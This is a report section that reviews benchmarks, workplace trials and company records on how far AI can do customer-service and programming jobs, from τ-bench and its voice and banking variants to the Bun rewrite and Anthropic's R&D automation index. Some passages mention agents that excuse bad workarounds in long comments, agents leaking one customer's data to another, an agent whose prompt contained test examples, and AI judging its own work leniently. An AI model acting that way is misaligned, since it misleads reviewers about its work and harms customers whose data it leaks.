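*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. In the realistic version, the line has background noise, and callers have various accents, cough, interrupt and talk to other people in the room. One misheard letter in a name can stop the agent from finding the account.

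GPT-5 completed 85% of these tasks by text. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Accents alone made xAI's agent complete 38% fewer tasks but hardly affected Google's. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failures and attributed 79% to 90% of them to the agent rather than the simulated caller.

Voice agents have improved very quickly since then. Sierra put the best voice score at 67% in April 2026, up from 30% the previous August and 29 points above the best realistic result in Ray and colleagues' paper. *DuplexWorld*, a voice benchmark from August 2026, covers six simulated settings, also reports pass^k, and includes a comparison with the τ series. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) extends the voice tests to other languages.

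The document test, τ-Banking, is much harder. An agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 connected documents before it changes a customer's account. In an update that covers Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Sierra reported about 63 points of room for improvement, which means the best agent succeeded about 37% of the time. Newer models may well do better.

| Tasks | Date | Success in one attempt | Model |
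|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, text | 2024 | 61% | GPT-4o |
| Airline, text | 2024 | 35% | GPT-4o |
| Telecom, text | 2025 | 49% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Shop, airline and telecom, text | Spring 2026 | About 85% | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Shop, airline and telecom, voice | April 2026 | 67% | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 |
| Banking with many documents | 2026 | About 37% | Best model in Sierra's update |

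The 85% for text is an average success rate, so the agent's pass^4 could be anywhere from 52% to 85%. It would be 52% if the agent had the same chance of success at every task, and 85% if it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others. An airline would want to know which is closer to the truth before letting the agent work alone.

### Business records and confidential information

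Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has its own benchmark, *CRMArena-Pro* (2025). Experts checked its tasks, which are set in a simulated company whose records refer to one another in complicated ways. The agent receives the whole request in one message in the single-turn version, but has to ask for missing details in the multi-turn version.

The leading agents succeeded at about 58% of single-turn tasks but only about 35% of multi-turn tasks. The drop was similar in τ²-bench when agents had to guide a customer, although the two experiments changed different things. The best agents succeeded at over 83% of single-turn tasks that involved carrying out a set workflow. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later gains on τ-bench suggest that current ones would score considerably higher.

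The agents also showed little awareness of confidentiality. Instructions to protect sensitive information helped, but often made the agents worse at their tasks. A τ-bench score could miss this problem, because an agent that gives one customer's address to another leaves the database unchanged. For a real company, such a leak could matter more than several failed refunds.

### Simulated customers and real ones

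Language models play the customers in all the τ benchmarks because people are slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using models instead of people changes the results. The study had 451 people play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

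The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that they need help with a return. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

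The study's most surprising result was that people thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that failed the database check and in only 67% of those that passed. The check was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the customer was satisfied with the outcome. It could still be correct, since a passenger who gets a refund against the rules will probably be delighted, but a benchmark score is a poor substitute for customers' opinions. Company resolution rates could hide the same disagreement, because a case can be closed without being handled correctly.

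Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. GPT-4o, as the agent, scored 67% in the shop with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the tasks.

Simulation sometimes made the agent look worse. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on the hardest tasks, which it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Chance probably explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

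An average score can hide much worse service for some customers. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. The overall gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

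Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62% of failures with human customers and 40% with simulated ones. People misunderstood instructions or completed only part of the request. A good service worker is supposed to notice and correct such mistakes, so they should not excuse an agent's failure. But human staff would surely fail some of these tasks too, and neither study tested them with the same customers.

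Researchers are now testing simulators more systematically. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes one method, CUE, for checking whether simulated customers produce the same pattern of successes and failures as real ones. Better models may not fix unrealistic simulations, since Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic as customers.

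### Faulty tasks and short policies

Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer and counted its mistakes:

| Domain | Conversations with any simulator error | Conversations with an error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

At those rates, even a perfect agent would average about 90% across the three domains. This might help explain why GPT-5 and the later models in Sierra's comparison all scored around 85%, although Sierra has since corrected some tasks and newer simulators may make fewer mistakes.

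The tasks have needed repeated repairs. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton leaderboard, uses only selected airline tasks to get more reliable results. Another Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's prompt contained examples from the test. *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version from October, reports that the English original still contains impossible tasks and tasks without a single fixed answer, and that the original's method of combining scores overstates some models' performance.

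The policies are also unrealistically short. The airline's rules fill a few pages, and Yao and colleagues deliberately simplified them. An agent can read the whole policy before every reply, whereas a large company's rules are spread across many documents that may be hard to find. The much lower score on τ-Banking suggests that this difference matters a great deal, though banking tasks may be harder for other reasons.

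### Claim A for customer service

AI can already handle a good share of ordinary written requests when the rules are short and clear. The best text score is 85%, which would fall to about 71% if real customers lowered it by the same 14 points that separate people from the most favourable simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study. That is close enough to Gartner's prediction that AI will resolve 80% of common issues by 2029 to make it plausible, if common issues are no harder than the benchmark's tasks.

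Claim A also requires the imaginary airline desk to calm angry callers, notice fraud and solve problems that no written policy covers. Yao and colleagues gave every task in τ-bench exactly one correct outcome, so it has no cases that the policy leaves open. Its simulated customers also rarely get very angry. The benchmarks are therefore weakest at testing the work that would be hardest to automate.

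Customer service should be easier for AI than software work because calls are short, but METR's time horizons don't cover service work. In the original τ-bench experiments, conversations ended after at most 30 agent actions, so they didn't test whether an agent can follow a lost-luggage claim for a month.

Customer service lags code most clearly in reliability. A coding agent can discard a patch that fails its tests, but a service agent can't rerun a conversation with a confused customer, so it needs a higher success rate on its only attempt. It also has to detect when a person should take over the call. The policies in τ-bench tell agents to transfer requests they have no power to fulfill, but an agent that has misunderstood the customer won't recognize that a transfer is needed.

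## Workplace studies of programmers and customer-facing work

Benchmarks test AI alone on prepared tasks. Workplace studies measure real work, but most show only whether AI helps a worker, not whether it could do the worker's job. A pocket calculator makes an accountant faster but can't do the accounts, while a dishwasher does the dishes without making anyone faster at washing them by hand.

Assistance studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, while replacement studies compare AI with people on the same work. Claim A is about replacement, so it gets little direct support from workers getting more done with AI's help. Assistance studies do provide one indirect clue, because if AI were already doing most of the work on a task, the time a person spends on it should usually fall by more than half.

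### METR's trials with open-source developers

An early randomized trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools in the first half of 2025.

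Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
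| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain the savings. METR also considers the second trial unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part admitted to holding back some tasks. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

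Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI, and AI saves 5% on each. Two more tasks take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours each with it. AI would reduce the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured saving will be 5%. METR thinks this kind of selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real bias is probably smaller.

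The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls keeping tasks out of the study that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

Time had also become hard to measure. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent was running, and one never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, or a design in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. In May 2026 it also ran a survey about speed and the value of the work produced, though it warns that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

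The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI was doing a large part of certain tasks by early 2026, although METR's first group of developers was also confident about AI and turned out to be wrong.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A longer study followed programmers through a change of policy at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the company's engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the main code.

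*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time Claude Opus 4.6 was available. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

Other changes at the company could have caused part of that increase. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for the change in output among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. If an adopter went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those other developers went from 20 to 22, the estimated gain from AI would be 36% (30/22), not 50%. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use.

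The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Estimates of the average gain after adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on tool use and a lot of new code. Output rose by 44% in code bases created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This might help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, did so badly with AI.

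Engineers don't seem to have inflated their pull request count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, though they could easily have doubled it that way. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. These checks can't show whether the extra code was useful.

By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. If AI had been doing 90% of the engineers' work, each engineer could have produced about ten times as much in the same hours, but output per engineer only about doubled. Either writing code was a limited part of the job, or directing and checking the AI used up much of the time it saved. In both cases, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of an engineer's job it does.

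The company's reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Kind of review | Share of pull requests before | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

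These numbers bear on how much supervision AI needs, one of the five criteria for claim A. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, so people may previously have been checking more than necessary. But defects may also have been building up unnoticed. The data did not cover outages or how hard the code would be to maintain, and ruled out only a sudden drop in quality. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

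### Why more code brings fewer extra releases

The gains shrink further between writing code and publishing finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They covered three generations of tools from 2022 to 2026: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

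| What developers produced | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The researchers checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. But the developers were not randomly assigned, and most of the data came from public projects, so software that companies write for their own use is largely missing.

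Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The benefit of extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate a low elasticity, 0.25, so even a large increase in code cannot make up for a shortage of people to review and release it.

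For a single stage with equal weights on code and human effort, this elasticity gives:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

In this illustration, code, human effort and output all start at 1, and code and effort have equal weights. If AI multiplies code by 2.8 and effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code could not raise it above 1.26. Different weights would change that limit, but output would still have one as long as human effort did not grow.

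Coordination can cause this kind of delay even when the code is perfect. Before the imaginary hotel team can release a new booking screen, the payment company has to test it and the receptionists have to learn to use it, which takes them just as long even if AI writes the screen in an hour.

Demand can also limit output. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found moderately more new apps overall. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise, and a growing share of them had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

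These limits have different implications for claim A. A shortage of customers would hold back a team of excellent human programmers just as much, so it isn't evidence that AI can't do their work. But review and release planning are part of that work, so an AI that leaves both to people fails the test of range, however much code it writes. This could change quickly, since the company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its reviewing to AI within months.

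### AI that advises support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI in customer service, examined an AI tool that assisted 5,172 support agents at a large software firm and its subcontractors. The firm gave agents the tool at different times, which allowed a comparison between those who had it and those still waiting. The tool used a GPT model that is now more than three years old. It suggested replies based on each chat, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

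Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced and least skilled resolved about 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI tool had learned from the best agents and passed their habits on to the others. If so, its suggestions were better than a novice's own ideas and a little worse than an expert's. This is indirect evidence of what the AI could do, because people could discard its bad suggestions.

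The gains were largest on relatively rare problems, where agents had the least practice. This is an encouraging sign that AI could meet the criterion of handling unfamiliar cases, but a problem that is rare for one agent may still appear many times in a company's records. A problem new to the whole company, such as an airline's first volcanic ash cloud, would be a harder test.

The Chinese company Alibaba has tested AI both as an assistant to service agents and as a replacement for them on its shopping site Taobao. In January and February 2024, it first gave an AI assistant to some of 5,940 new service agents, chosen at random, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). The assistant took over some of the routine writing, so the agents could pay more attention to what each customer needed, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.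 A few months later, Alibaba let an AI agent talk to customers directly.

### AI that answers customers itself

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on that second experiment, which ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 and involved 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI on standard requests and handle all other requests themselves. The other 345 handled every request without the AI.

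Alibaba considered fewer than 10% of chats standard enough for the AI, so even a perfect agent would have left more than 90% to people, and this agent often needed help with the chats it was given. The experiment is strong evidence that AI could not handle the full range of the job in August 2024. It can't show how many chats Alibaba would assign to a 2026 model.

The AI shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. It also substantially lowered customers' ratings of the chats it handled. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, but the share was similar in both groups.

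Workers usually preserved the quality of service when monitoring software passed them a chat because the problem was too hard for the AI. They were less successful when the software passed them a chat because the customer was upset, and they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. By then the customer was often already angry. Workers did better when they noticed trouble and stepped in early, but this requires them to keep watching the AI, which takes up some of the time the AI saves.

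The workers with AI also gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality hardly changed. The staff had partly made up for the AI's weaker service, so an airline that looked only at the overall result might wrongly conclude that the AI was as good as its staff.

AI does better with simpler conversations. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments at an online retailer, where shoppers asked about products, promotions and delivery before buying. AI replies raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, and their effect was not statistically different from that of human replies. AI and people together raised sales by 25.0% compared with no service. AI seems to have been a reasonable substitute for staff on this narrow range of questions, though people could still add something.

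AI can also make decisions about money. In Fang, Yuan and Zhang's *When AI Decides*, an online retailer ran an experiment with nearly one million customers. AI offered some of them a partial refund that let them keep the product, while the others had to return it for a full refund. Because the experiment tested a new refund policy and AI judgement together, it can't show whether AI decides better than a person would.

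### Interviews, donations and debts

Some of the strongest results come from work that depends on conversation. Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2026) tested AI voice agents that interviewed applicants for real jobs. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The direct comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 of them (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026).

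Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more likely to stay at least 30 days, according to Jabarian and Henkel's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had not expected this. The people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, which suggests that the additional offers did not come from lower standards. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did well because it covered topics consistently while still responding to each applicant, which gave recruiters more useful information.

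In this experiment too, AI did one step of the job well and created more work for people at the next. It replaced recruiters at interviewing, but they still evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of those interviews.

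*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The first three measured how far a text conversation changed someone's view of a political issue. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI shifted views 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

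In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them an incentive to do well.

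AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Real fundraisers wouldn't impose that limit, so a charity could use the advantage. It would be less useful at the airline's service desk, where a stranded passenger probably wants a correct answer more than a long, persuasive one.

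The effects also faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still larger than the effect of human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on whether people chose to donate again. The participants were volunteers in paid online studies, and the canvassers had to type, which may not be their most persuasive way to communicate.

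By contrast, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues, found AI substantially less effective than human callers at collecting late payments on consumer loans. Lenders could close much of the gap by switching to human callers after six days. But a year later, borrowers who first heard from AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

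The two studies of persuasion differ in too many ways to identify what caused their different results. Choi and colleagues' calls were by phone, probably with older AI, and borrowers had to pay with their own money, while Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were giving away a bonus they had just received. Success in one kind of persuasive conversation is therefore weak evidence of success in another, even within the same line of work.

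### Which studies test claim A

Replacement studies are the most relevant to claim A, but each covers only part of a job. Assistance studies are useful mainly for understanding supervision and the work that people still do.

| Study | What AI did | Date of the AI | Relevance to claim A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Helped developers | Early 2025 | Indirect; measures time saved |
| He and colleagues | Wrote most pull requests and reviewed many | 2025 to early 2026 | Partial; covers supervision |
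| Demirer and colleagues | Helped developers or completed tasks for them | 2022 to 2026 | Partial; shows which stages still need people |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | 2023 or earlier | Indirect; mainly productivity |
| Wang and colleagues | Handled standard chats under supervision | 2024 | Direct, for range and supervision |
| *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* | Answered shoppers alone | 2025 or earlier | Direct, for one kind of question |
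| Jabarian and Henkel | Conducted interviews | 2025 or earlier | Direct, for one task |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuaded people alone | 2025 to 2026 | Direct, for one task |
| Choi and colleagues | Called borrowers | 2025 or earlier | Direct, for one task |

The dates of these studies matter as much as their designs. The only experiment here that measures how much of a service desk's work AI could take on used a 2024 system, so it is a poor guide to AI in 2026 and a worse one to AI in 2030. The most recent direct comparison, on fundraising, tested only one skill, which AI is very good at.

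A registered trial, *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, comes closer to testing the range of a service job. In its three experiments, scheduled for March to October 2026, AI and human service agents handle the same kinds of inquiry. Hired students play the customers, working from cards that state what each one wants, and the mix of tasks varies between experiments. If AI matches people on single requests but does worse when a customer has several, then tests of one task at a time overestimate how much of the job it can do. Students working from cards may still be easier to serve than real customers, like the simulated customers in τ-bench.

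## Company records of AI in use

An experiment like Alibaba's gives AI a small part of a job for a few weeks. Companies have given AI far more real work and published figures about the results, but they choose which figures to publish, and most of them gain from good ones. Anthropic and Salesforce sell the AI they report on. Klarna, a payments company whose chatbot became the best-known example of AI in customer service, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

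### What share of code AI writes

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. But Google's researchers had already reported 50% in June 2024. They counted the characters programmers accepted from AI autocomplete as a share of all characters accepted or typed by hand, excluding pasted text. If a programmer types 500 characters, accepts 500 from AI and pastes 1,000 from an older file, this method gives 50%, even though AI wrote only 25% of the characters added to the program.

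Anthropic explains how it measures Claude's share of its code better than most companies explain their own figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated automatically.

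In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Seven months later, news articles quoted him as saying that it already did so at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that this earlier version of the claim was probably untrue.

The share of code also doesn't measure how often the AI succeeded. To estimate that, Anthropic has Claude judge whether each session with its programming tool achieved what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. Claude may judge its own work leniently,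 and it still found that about a quarter of the open-ended sessions did not clearly succeed.

Checking the code has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it still has good reason to keep people involved.

A later Anthropic study found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that the study drew on internal data and 17 interviews, and that one engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The 80% figure may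 exaggerate how much help the agents need, because an agent that asks a question at 6 p.m. could wait 15 hours, until the engineer returns the next morning, for a one-word reply.

### A C compiler and the rewriting of Bun

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a chip can run. They worked in parallel for about two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system.

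Carlini left the coding to the agents, but he designed the tests and the system that kept the agents working. When they all got stuck on the same bug in the kernel, he used an existing compiler, GCC, to split the problem into parts they could work on separately. The finished compiler still needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and adding new features often broke existing ones.

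Bun provides stronger evidence, because people use the result. It is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Claude do it:

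1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the old code should look in the new language, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory.
2. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.
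4. Agents fixed the errors that stopped the new code from compiling, then worked through the failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

Up to about 64 agents worked at once. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, and Sumner merged the result on 14 May after every test passed on all six platforms. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year.

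He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting how they worked. At first they undid one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later they added long comments to excuse bad workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also stresses that the job took much more than typing one prompt.

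The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and the team has fixed all of them. In one, a line of code combined a check with an action the program needed. Rust removes checks of that kind from the version users receive, so the action was removed too. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig version.

Sumner has an obvious interest in the story. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. But outsiders can check parts of his account. He wrote that Claude Code had been running on the new Bun since June, and Willison found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code higher than any stable release.

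The project suited AI very well because the old program defined the correct behaviour and Bun's tests already contained about a million checks that worked in either language. Much of the work was translating one file after another, which METR would not count as one long task. Getting all the files to work together was harder and is better evidence that AI can carry out a long project. The imaginary hotel team, however, does not start with a complete working copy of the software it has to build.

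Successes like these are also more likely than failures to reach the public. Sumner did not at first expect the rewrite to work. If he had given up after a week, Anthropic would have had little reason to publicize the attempt.

### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the index's scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

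In August, Claude led 26% of the work covered by Anthropic's index, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% is therefore a rough estimate by an interested party, but the level Anthropic counts as leading is close to what claim A requires, and roughly three quarters of the work fell short of it.

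Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open problem of how to use a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Performance had a known floor and ceiling, so a computer could score every attempt. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method they found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

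How much all this speeds up Anthropic depends enormously on what you measure:

| Measure | Speed-up | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Staff, in informal Slack polls |
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | About 4 times | Median of 130 research staff |
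| Progress of Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | METR |
| Research compared with no AI, August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Anthropic |

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the true gain, and thinks the fourfold estimate was somewhat high too. METR gave the Slack polls very little weight. People answered them casually, and a researcher who works faster may only start waiting for computing power sooner.

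The last row comes from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. The company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Estimates rose quickly after that. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 times from the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 times from METR in November.

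METR's figure of 1.9 does not necessarily contradict the August report, because the two figures have different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace before October 2025 and attributed 80% of the increase to AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that help the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made the work about 1.6 times as fast. This calculation leaves out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, and both inputs, the 1.9 and the 80%, are very uncertain. Still, METR's estimate is compatible with a speed-up of less than two from AI alone.

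METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on any company in this field. METR spent 11 weeks on it and saw results from models Anthropic had not released. But Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see.

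METR's result also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warnings that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

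In an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey that the company used as evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### How companies count resolved cases

A customer-service AI closes a case when the conversation ends without a person taking over. Such cases are easy to count, but the customer may have left because the answer was good or because they lost patience. Intercom, which charges for each case its service agent Fin resolves, counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help.

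A hypothetical airline receives 1,000 contacts in a week. Its AI closes 600 of them, but 120 of those customers give up or come back with the same problem.

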